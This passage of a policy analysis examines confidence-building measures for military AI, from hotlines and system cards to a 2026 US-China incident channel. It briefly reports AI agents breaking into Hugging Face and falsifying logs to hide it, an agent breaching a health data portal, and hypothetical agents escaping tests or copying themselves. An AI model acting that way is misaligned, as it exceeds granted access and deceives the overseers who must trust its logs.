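*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) proposes seven CBMs for foundation models. The proposals came from a workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The contributors' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but no Chinese or Russian institution, although some participants stayed anonymous.

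A hotline lets one government ask another whether a person or a machine caused an incident. The answer may be false, and it may reveal how much control commanders have over their systems. The other side may also refuse to answer, as the Chinese military did when the American defence secretary called in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Some researchers thought Chinese officers saw openness as a disadvantage, while another thought they feared blame for delivering bad news. According to the proceedings, if there are three major military powers, one might also exploit crisis messages between the other two.

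In incident sharing, a company or government reports a failure so that others can look for the same fault in their own systems. The reporting party may leave out its most embarrassing failures, and an honest report may show an enemy how to cause the failure again. Other industries reduce this risk by removing names or sending reports to a trusted third party. The participants could not agree on what counts as an incident. They distinguished a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as designing a biological agent, from large-scale misuse of a model, such as spreading disinformation.

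Developers publish "system cards", which describe a model's purpose, where it fails and what testers found. A card for a military system could also explain how operators tend to misuse it or rely on it too much. Such a card might have helped when experts disagreed about what a Turkish-made drone had done in Libya, after a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

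System cards reveal little about how a developer built the model, but outsiders often cannot check their claims. The workshop proceedings explain that a card may describe the base model, while the public can use only a later version with added safeguards. A state could exaggerate its model's abilities to deter a rival, or understate them to surprise one.

With **content provenance**, the maker of an image, recording or text attaches evidence of where it came from. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A government could promise, even on its own, to label any AI-generated material it uses in diplomacy. Other governments would learn the origin of labelled material, but a missing label would prove nothing. Compressing an image also removes some watermarks, and a forger can add a watermark to a genuine picture to make it look fake.

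In **joint red-teaming**, testers from several organisations try to make a model misbehave. They all see the same failures, which is more convincing than reading about them. However, the owner has to let them use the model and can choose which version they test.

In table-top exercises, officials or experts act out a crisis and learn how the other side makes decisions. Participants may reveal more of their procedures than they intended, or act more cautiously than they would in a real crisis. According to the proceedings, states with little trust in each other find even simulations hard to organise.

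Developers exchange sets of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and tests of whether it does. This helps small developers that cannot hire specialists. But a good test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent may contain sensitive information. American export rules restrict some of this information, so many companies test only with material that the rules do not cover. A model can therefore pass these tests and still give out more dangerous information.

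By late 2026 companies and governments had taken up several of these measures, but hardly any operated between rival states:

| Measure | Practice by late 2026 | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Older military lines remain in use | The United States announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026 |
| Incident sharing | Public databases collect cases; members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information on threats and flaws | None publicly known |
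| Model documentation | Leading companies routinely publish system cards | Rivals can read them, but they seldom cover military versions |
| Content provenance | Several large companies attach origin data; China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 | Separate schemes, with no known agreement between rivals |
| Joint red-teaming | British and American government testers examined a model together in 2024; OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | None publicly known |
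| Table-top exercises | Used among allies | None publicly known between governments |
| Datasets and evaluations | Companies and the UK AI Security Institute publish tests and testing software | Rivals can download them, but no exchange is publicly known |

The most widely adopted measures were mostly ones that a single company or government could take alone. A Chinese general, for example, can read an American company's system card without an agreement between the two governments. But the card describes a commercial product, and the American military may run an adapted version on a classified network.

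### Adapting the Vienna Document

Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, focuses on armed forces rather than companies. He doubts that rivals will publish system cards for military AI, because no army wants to reveal its software's weaknesses. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) argues that a neighbour may care less about how well a surveillance drone's software works than about why the drone is at the border. He therefore proposes that states share information about the equipment and its deployment but keep the software secret. He covers AI only in the kinds of equipment that the Vienna Document already lists, such as tanks and combat aircraft, so he leaves out warships and nuclear command systems.

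Miotto does not expect states to amend the document while Russia's war in Ukraine continues. He recommends that they use its provisions voluntarily and that states outside Europe copy them.

Members of the OSCE already exchange defence plans covering their forces, training, equipment and budgets. Miotto proposes that defence ministries add spending on AI, research, AI-equipped weapons and any new doctrine for using them. Other members could ask about these plans at the OSCE's yearly review, at its seminars on military doctrine or during study visits. They would learn what a rival plans to do with military AI over the next few years, and might also learn what that rival cannot yet do.

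The breadth of AI makes budget figures for AI easy to misread. If an army buys a tank whose navigation uses AI, it could report the price of the whole tank, the price of the software or nothing. Doctrine is more useful to share, because an army can explain what it wants its drones to do without putting a price on the AI in them.

**Hazardous incidents.** Under the Vienna Document, a state whose forces are involved in a dangerous military incident should explain it to the others through a named contact, and any affected state can ask for an explanation. Miotto applies this to a drone that strays into a rival's airspace because its navigation fails. The state that owns the drone would report the location, the type of drone and what happened, perhaps over the OSCE's existing communications network. The rival would then know that the owner calls the flight an accident, but the owner could be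 lying to excuse a deliberate flight. If the owner is telling the truth, it has admitted a fault that an enemy might exploit.

States that deploy a new type of major weapon must demonstrate it to the other members. An army could show how an armoured vehicle plans its route and changes course around an obstacle. Visitors would see what the vehicle does and hear what it is for, without seeing the model or its training data. Miotto thinks some states would do this willingly, even in front of adversaries, because it shows off their strength.

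However, the host chooses the route and the weather. Visitors who watch a vehicle avoid ten obstacles do not know how many it hit in rehearsal, or whether the host has disabled some of its abilities for the demonstration. The obligation also applies only when a state deploys a new type of weapon, so an army could give an old tank new abilities with a software update without having to demonstrate them. States would therefore have to agree which updates require a demonstration.

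Miotto leaves out the document's rules on observing military activities, which he considers too intrusive. His proposal is realistic about what rivals would accept, but they would learn mainly about plans and equipment and little about whether the AI is safe.

### What states told UNIDIR

At its May 2024 workshop, UNIDIR also asked the government delegates which measures they would accept and which they thought would work. The delegates came from all of the UN's regional groups. Puscas does not give their number, and she warns that a larger group might have answered differently.

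She gave them a list of ten possible measures, most with two ways to carry them out. They scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for its political acceptability and once for its likely impact. These are the averages:

| Measure | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Publicly commit to write one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Share advice on writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
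| Common definitions and standards for AI safety | Exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | A new international forum or similar mechanism | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish how reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| | Fund training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Talks between armed forces | Discuss scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Discuss uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
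| Civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity | Support research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Unofficial exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Measures for particular uses of AI | Agree on high-risk uses and principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Autonomous weapons | A code of conduct | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Testing and evaluation | Voluntarily publish good practice and lessons | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-proliferation and misuse | Strengthen controls at home | 3.3 | 3.3 |
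| | Bring experts together internationally | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| A UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI | Set one up | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates found national strategies the most acceptable, but expected agreements on particular high-risk uses to have the most impact. Such agreements could include a promise not to use AI for some tasks. Puscas suggests that they scored lower on acceptability because they involve a commitment, while a national strategy requires little of a government. Talks between armed forces about dangerous scenarios scored near the top for both acceptability and expected impact, as did international meetings of experts on non-proliferation and misuse.

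Across the whole list, however, acceptability was a poor guide to impact. Nine of the sixteen options scored higher on impact, six scored higher on acceptability and one scored the same on both. The correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. It falls to about 0.1 without the option of a UN expert group, which scored lowest on both. Small differences mean little, because in a group of 30 an average moves by 0.1 if three people change their score by one point.

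Delegates rated publishing good practice in testing as one of the more acceptable options, but below average for impact. They also preferred training other states' legal reviewers to publishing how their own reviews work. In both cases, they were more willing to offer general help than to disclose or promise something specific.

Puscas thinks the low scores for new bodies reflect a fear of duplication and a shortage of staff in small delegations, not a lack of interest in safety. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". She suspects that some states scored a code of conduct for autonomous weapons lower because they wanted a treaty and feared that a code would weaken the case for one.

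Measures for particular uses of AI received the highest impact score. The delegates seem to have expected more from these measures than from exchanging general information about AI.

### Lessons from the European Union

The European Union has written detailed rules for a technology it could not define narrowly. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by use. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause harm. It allows others, such as hiring software, if developers meet requirements on risk, data and human oversight. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and spam filters have almost no special duties. The act exempts systems made only for military purposes, but Romansky thinks military negotiators could learn four things from it:

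1. Turn principles into specific duties. Instead of agreeing that AI should be "traceable", say which records a developer must keep.
2. Begin with the risks, and sort uses by how much harm they could do.
3. Give companies and outside experts a formal role. The EU had an expert group on AI before it drafted the law.
4. Create a body that can collect information, develop tests and perhaps arrange audits.

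Sorting uses by risk is the most helpful of these for a broad technology. Two rivals could each publish which military uses they prohibit, which need senior approval and which need no such approval. Each would learn where the other sees danger without having to define AI. If one listed early warning as low-risk, the other could ask about that at the next meeting.

Such lists would reveal some priorities and could mislead, because an outsider cannot see how an army classifies a particular system. For example, the same foundation model might summarise holiday requests in one office and intelligence reports in another. An army could list it in the lowest category for the first use and never mention the second.

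The EU can also require its developers to show their records to the authorities on request and can enforce the law in court, powers that rival states do not have over each other. Even so, it has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An oversight body for military AI would need states to open their records voluntarily, and most would probably withhold anything important. Romansky says the years of negotiation themselves built trust among EU members, which is plausible, but they were already close partners.

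### A sample declaration

One document could combine these proposals. Suppose country A, which operates uncrewed patrol boats, sends its neighbour B a declaration every January about how it tested military AI in the past year. The details below are invented.

| Entry | What A declares | Can B check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The telephone number of an office that answers day and night | Yes, by calling |
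| Approval rules | A published directive naming the offices that approve each class of system | B can read the rules but must trust A to follow them |
| Systems tested | 23 tested, of which 4 failed | No |
| Standard for patrol boats | 1,000 simulated encounters and 40 at sea, never closer than 500 metres | Partly: B can watch some of the encounters at sea |
| Sea trials | 12 days in a stated area | Mostly, with ships, aircraft or satellites |
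| Incidents | 10, each with a date, a place and a cause | Partly: B may have seen some, but must trust A on the causes |
| Software updates | 31 since approval, all tested again | No |
| Demonstration | Two officers from B may watch a boat in June | Yes, but only what A chooses to show |
| Human approval | No system fires unless a person approves | No |

B can best check the entries about contact with other people or the movement of boats. It has to take on trust the entries about software updates and human approval, which matter most in a war.

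B can learn very little from the figure of 23 systems by itself, because states have no agreed way to count AI systems. But if A keeps counting the same way, B can compare one year with the next. If the figure fell from 23 to 5 while A was buying many more boats, B would have a good reason to call the contact office.

B also learns that A changes its software about every twelve days, which would help B judge how quickly A could correct a weakness in a war. A might therefore report only that it tests every update. That would protect A better, but B would have less to compare from year to year.

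### Does uncheckable information build confidence?

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. A careful government would declare that it tests every update, and so would a careless one that wanted to look careful. If both are equally likely to send the message, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the message should not change B's belief about whether A is careful. On this view, much of A's declaration is worthless, and it could be harmful if B relaxed because of it.

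This objection is strongest when the two sides' interests conflict. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information when interests partly coincide, and can carry more when they coincide more closely. If A's boat loses its radio link and drifts towards B, both sides want to avoid a fight, so B has some reason to believe A's warning, but it has much less reason to believe what A says about how well A's boats would fight.

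A statement can also be more credible when it embarrasses the government that makes it. A government that only wanted to impress its neighbour would leave out four failed tests. CNAS adds that public statements about testing mean more when a state also spends heavily on testing, since a careless government would be less willing to pay for laboratories and test ranges.

Romansky argues that exchanging information can build confidence without verification if the measures focus on behaviour and communication. This argument is convincing for the contact office, because B finds out whether the office answers. It is less convincing for the 31 software updates, because B sees no behaviour related to them.

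Reputation gives A another reason to tell the truth. Suppose that being believed is worth *v* to A each year, that B discovers a lie with probability *q*, and that B never believes A again once it does. If *δ* again measures how much A values next year compared with this one, a single lie does not pay when:

gain from the lie ≤ q × v × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

With a 20 per cent chance of discovery and a *δ* of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.8*v*, so A would lie only for a gain worth more than 1.8 years of being believed. If A expects relations to collapse soon, so that *δ* is only 0.5, it falls to 0.2*v*. Reputation therefore discourages small lies in ordinary years, but not a large one just before an attack. It also does little to deter a state that nobody believes, because its *v* is close to zero.

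Repetition makes lies harder to keep up, provided that B can compare the declarations with something. Suppose B's own radar and ships would notice any one of A's incidents with a probability of 20 per cent. If A hides five incidents in a year, the chance that B knows of at least one of them is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent

If A hides only one, the chance is 20 per cent. But if A hides one every year, it rises to 67 per cent after five years. B could also compare A's account with commercial satellite images, press reports and what other neighbours have seen. If A is honest, these comparisons help it too, because each match gives B a reason to believe A's next declaration.

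The breadth of AI limits how much states can cross-check. B's radar can detect an incident with a patrol boat, but not a bad forecast by A's planning software. B may believe what A declares about that software because A's entries on boats have always been accurate. A could exploit this by reporting every incident at sea truthfully for years and lying only about the software. B should therefore judge each entry by the evidence for it, however accurate the other entries have been.

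## What have states agreed so far?

Since 2023 states have produced declarations, summit texts and UN resolutions on military AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Nearly all of these commitments are voluntary. Some cover every military use of AI, while others cover a single decision, such as whether to use a nuclear weapon. If breadth makes agreement hard, the narrower texts should have the support of more states or contain stronger commitments.

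### All of military AI at once

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised text that November. The declaration defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, which covers truck routing as well as targeting. This very broad definition, combined with fairly light duties, avoided the problem of defining AI precisely.

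States that endorse the declaration support ten measures for their own armed forces. For example, lawyers should review new systems, senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and engineers should test each system throughout its life. Operators should learn not to trust software too readily, and should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are sensible, but a rival could observe very little of how a state carries them out. The endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides for itself what is appropriate.

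Under one of the ten measures, states should give their military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and design it to fulfil them. A navy can do this for a model that recognises ships, but the measure is harder to apply to foundation models. An army that gives its staff a general language model would have to write down each permitted use, and could not easily stop an officer from using it for something else.

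The February version also committed states to human control of decisions about nuclear weapons. This was the declaration's most specific promise, and the November version left it out. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, many of them American allies, but neither China nor Russia had. Representatives of the endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and divided the follow-up work between groups. Their armies may have learned from one another, but few of these states were likely to fight each other.

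A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, begun by the Netherlands and South Korea, aimed to include China. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text with 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them. One of the principles was a modest CBM, under which states should, where national security allows, share information about how they oversee military AI.

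Support fell, perhaps because the texts became more specific or because the American government changed between the second and third summits. Three summits are too few to separate the two explanations. Breadth alone cannot explain the decline, because the scope was all of military AI each time.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, first reached agreement on AI at the United Nations by limiting their resolutions to non-military uses. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, both without a vote.

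The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first resolution on military AI that December. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and it asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The Assembly passed it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States and China voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against. A second resolution, in December 2025, called for informal exchanges, which states held in Geneva in June 2026. UNIDIR followed with a forum and a lexicon of terms in October 2026. None of these steps required governments to change what their armed forces did.

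### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other part of military AI, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members, who decide by consensus, adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are one of the few texts on military AI that the United States, China and Russia have all accepted.

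The members then tried to write something firmer. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an "instrument" and to report by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The word "instrument" left open whether the result would be a new treaty or a political statement. The experts used a description of an autonomous weapon close to the one in the American Directive 3000.09. Autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject than "military AI", and after ten years of meetings the delegates had at least a shared draft to negotiate from.

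Narrowing the subject to autonomous weapons did not end political disagreement. Under the consensus rule, any member can block a text, so the draft could include only what the most reluctant military power would accept. Many governments therefore also raised the issue in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The resolution received seven more votes in favour than the one on all military AI that month, but also ten more abstentions.

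### Human control, from nuclear launch to "major" operations

The narrowest promise concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they would keep people in control of the actions critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a single sentence that both governments published. Four of the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had then made some version of the promise.

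In 2025, other states turned the same idea into a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and several nuclear powers resisted it. The General Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution was only slightly broader than the Lima sentence, covering the systems that inform and transmit a decision as well as the decision itself. It would also have given states without nuclear weapons a say in how the nuclear powers run their forces.

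In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to go further. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described the result on CNBC. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave two versions. One was that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

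These two promises are very different. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version, read literally, might forbid this. The second would forbid almost nothing, since no government is known to start major operations without a human decision. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the intermediate question of whether a commander could approve an operation once or would have to approve each strike.

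VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military AI, so its wording cannot be checked. The Chinese account was also more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

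Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration the same day, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. It does not mention AI, although a promise of human control over nuclear launch would have fitted easily beside the statement that a nuclear war must never be fought.

| Text | Scope | Support | United States, China and Russia | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | All military AI | 58 states by late 2024 | United States only | Review, test and oversee systems at home |
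| Summit in Spain, 2026 | All military AI | 35 of 85 states | None | 20 principles, including some sharing of information |
| UN resolution, 2024 | All military AI | 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions | United States and China for, Russia against | Apply existing law; submit views |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Autonomous weapons | Consensus of the treaty's members | All three | People remain responsible for using weapons |
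| UN resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions | United States and Russia against | Reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Two states | United States and China | People control the decision |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major" military operations, or all military decisions | Two states | United States and China | A person is involved; known only from Bessent's account |

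Narrower texts have not won support from more states. The broadest UN resolution on military AI won far more votes than the one on nuclear command, probably because it called for much less. But the narrow texts are clearer. An official who reads the Lima sentence knows which decision it covers. The Shenzhen understanding covers more of what armies do, but its meaning depends on the word "major", which neither government has defined.

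### The incident channel between the United States and China

The Biden administration held one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The present dialogue began in September 2026, after a summer of accidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to a VOA article on the dialogue, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent breached a Chinese ministry's systems, China would have to work out whether the US government had sent it.

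The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during the eighth round of economic talks, under existing trade arrangements. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent focused on the incident channel in these meetings, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the White House announced the outcome on 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington.

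One advantage of using the trade talks was that the two men already met regularly and had their leaders' attention. But neither man runs a military, and if a drone caused the incident, the people who knew what had happened would be in the defence ministries.

The US and Chinese governments described the arrangement in nearly the same terms. The White House fact sheet announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese wording, which appears in the business magazine Caixin with Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also describes a dialogue and a channel for these purposes, but calls the subject artificial intelligence rather than super intelligence.

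The United States and China have set up a dialogue on AI without agreeing on what to call its subject. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use that name. On 28 September a spokesman for China's foreign ministry still spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). Among researchers, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, so an official who took the American name literally might think the dialogue covered only such systems. This probably makes little difference in practice, since the White House uses the two terms for the same thing.

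The United States and China had limited ambitions. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China took the same view. Xi, however, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said on a panel covered by VOA that the summit's limited results might be about as much as the relationship allowed. He still thought the dialogue could help each government understand the dangers of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure.

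On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of its purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

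The exchange on testing will probably be harder to arrange than the alert channel, because the two sides must first agree on which models to discuss and how much to reveal about them. Abiri suggests that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would be more useful than a general exchange of views, but it would also involve the two governments in discussing how they regulate their own companies.

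By late November the channel was still mostly a plan. United Daily News reports that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, and a few days before that date Caixin still described it as upcoming. The experts who spoke to VOA had modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the easiest step would be to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a breakthrough, but thought that even a small agreement could support later ones.

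### What the channel would need

A government can warn another about an accident only if it knows the accident happened. The agents that caused the trouble in 2026 belonged to a private company, so officials in Washington would depend on the company to tell them. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

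American and Chinese rules on reporting incidents differ widely. A 2025 California law required developers of the largest AI models to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Chinese rules from the same year gave operators of important networks only hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but those rules were not written for AI models. If an American agent broke into a Chinese server and the company took the full 15 days to report it, the server's owner could easily discover the break-in first, and Beijing would already suspect an attack by the time it received the warning.

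Officials who learn of an incident need a rule for deciding whether to pass it on. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to pass on. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

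A threshold that is too low would fill the channel with trivial messages. Suppose companies report 2,000 incidents a year to their government. If officials forward one in a hundred, the other side receives 20 notices, few enough for a specialist to study each one. If they forward one in five, it receives 400, more than one a day, and a serious warning may wait behind reports of minor chatbot faults. If they forward one in a thousand, it receives only two, and staff on both sides may have little practice when a serious warning arrives.

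Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Diplomats could translate a message about an escaped agent but could not work out which addresses the receiving country should block. The staff would also need a quick way to reach senior people. Sisson thinks that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both leaders should hear about it soon.

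The last requirement is that neither side loses too much by using the channel. Triolo thought that it could remain useful when relations were tense, but that it would last only if the two governments protected sensitive information. A full report on an escaped agent would explain how it got into the foreign server, and so would describe a method of attack. It might also expose a weakness in the company's own security. A first notice could leave most of this out and give only:

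- when the agent was active and which addresses it reached;
- whether anyone has stopped it;
- a sign by which engineers can recognise it on a network;
- a name and a number for questions.

That information is enough for the other side to protect itself, and it reveals little about how the model works. Like any incident report, the notice could be a lie, but the receiving state's engineers could at least check whether the agent had stopped at the time given in the notice and whether it had accessed any addresses not on the list.

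### Which incidents would trigger a notice?

After the Shenzhen meeting, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained to VOA that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The shortage of scenarios also makes it hard to set a threshold. Three hypothetical incidents show how much the choice of threshold matters.

An American company is testing an AI agent when it gets out of its test environment, logs in to a Chinese shipping firm's server with a stolen password, and copies some files. The company notices after six hours and shuts the agent down, and nothing is damaged.

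Criminals in a third country download a model that a Chinese company has released openly. They use it to attack an American hospital group, which cancels operations for two days.

Planning software at a Chinese naval headquarters mistakes a gathering of fishing boats for preparations to land troops. A commander moves 20 aircraft to a forward base. His analysts find the error eleven hours later.

The experts in VOA's article were describing likely subjects for the channel, not drafting a rule, but their suggestions can serve as tests. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI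 research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

| Test | Escaped agent | Hospital | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Yes | Only if the model acted largely by itself | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes, although it was no accident | No |
| Accident in research, or deliberate attack (Sisson) | Yes, an accident | Yes, an attack | Neither |

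None of the three incidents passes all three tests, and the forecast passes none, even though it is the most likely of the three to lead to shooting. American satellites would photograph the aircraft, and analysts in Washington would have to guess why they had moved. The tests miss the forecast because they were suggested for accidents with advanced models and for cyberattacks, which were in the news that summer. To cover all three incidents, a threshold based on the technology would also have to cover nearly every software fault in either country.

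Officials could instead ask how an incident would look from the other side. A state has reason to send a notice when:

d × b × L > c

Here *d* is the chance that the other state finds out about the incident on its own, and *b* is the chance that it then believes the incident was deliberate. *L* is the harm from the dispute that would follow, and *c* is the harm from sending the notice, in embarrassment and lost secrets. The figures below are invented.

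For the escaped agent, suppose *d* is 60 per cent and *b* is 50 per cent, so their product is 30 per cent. A notice is then worth sending if the dispute would be more than about three times as bad as the embarrassment. While the false forecast is only on a screen, *d* might be 2 per cent and *b* 50 per cent, and the dispute would have to be a hundred times as bad. Once the aircraft have moved, *d* might be 90 per cent and *b* 70 per cent, and the dispute would have to be only about 1.6 times as bad.

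This rule needs no definition of AI, and the Chinese headquarters would not have to admit that a program was involved. It could report that the aircraft had moved because of a mistaken assessment and would return by a certain hour, and the United States could check by satellite that they did. A navy might find such a mistake very hard to admit to a rival, so *c* could be large enough to keep it silent.

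The hospital attack would call for a different kind of message. Because the criminals ran the model on their own computers, the Chinese government would probably not know about the attack until the Americans told it, so it could not send a warning. The American government would instead want to ask whether the model's developer had seen similar misuse or knew how to detect it. EconoTimes reports that Bessent expects each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models", which leaves it unclear whether a model still belongs to a country once anyone can download it. The two governments would not have to settle that if the channel allowed questions as well as warnings.

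The rule also leaves out some incidents that researchers worry about most. If a model in a sealed laboratory tried to copy itself, a rival would be very unlikely to find out, so *d* would be near zero and the state would gain nothing by reporting it. The warning might still help the other country, whose developers could meet the same problem. That would be a reason for specialists to discuss the case in the dialogue some weeks later, and to reserve the channel for events that the other side might mistake for an attack.

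## Is breadth the main obstacle, or is it rivalry?

The main alternative to the claim about breadth is that confidence-building measures fail when states distrust each other or gain from secrecy, whatever technology the measures cover. If a Chinese naval headquarters never told Washington about a mistaken forecast, for example, the breadth of AI might have nothing to do with its silence. Officers seldom want to admit an error to a rival, whether the error came from planning software or a misread map.

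If rivalry is the main obstacle, hostile states should have trouble with confidence-building measures even when these cover ships, troops and missiles, which outsiders can see and count. If the main obstacle is breadth, measures on a dual-use technology should fail even among states that get on reasonably well.

### Ships and aircraft in the Pacific

The United States and China have had a CBM for their ships and aircraft since 1998, when the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up regular meetings between their armed forces. The agreement contained no rules for encounters. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. In 2014 the two governments agreed on rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft.

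The rules did not stop dangerous flying. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. In August 2022 China cancelled the meetings where the two sides would have discussed such cases, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. American officials then reported fewer risky intercepts, and the meetings resumed in April 2024. The aircraft and the rules were the same throughout, so the change in behaviour probably came from politics.

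The two sides also disagree about what makes the encounters dangerous. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) described the talks held in Shanghai that April as an effort to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by the Chinese navy and air force. Beijing objects to the American presence itself, saying that U.S. patrols and exercises with allies in the South China Sea threaten regional stability, as Dang (2026) reports. A rule about how close two aircraft may fly cannot resolve that objection.

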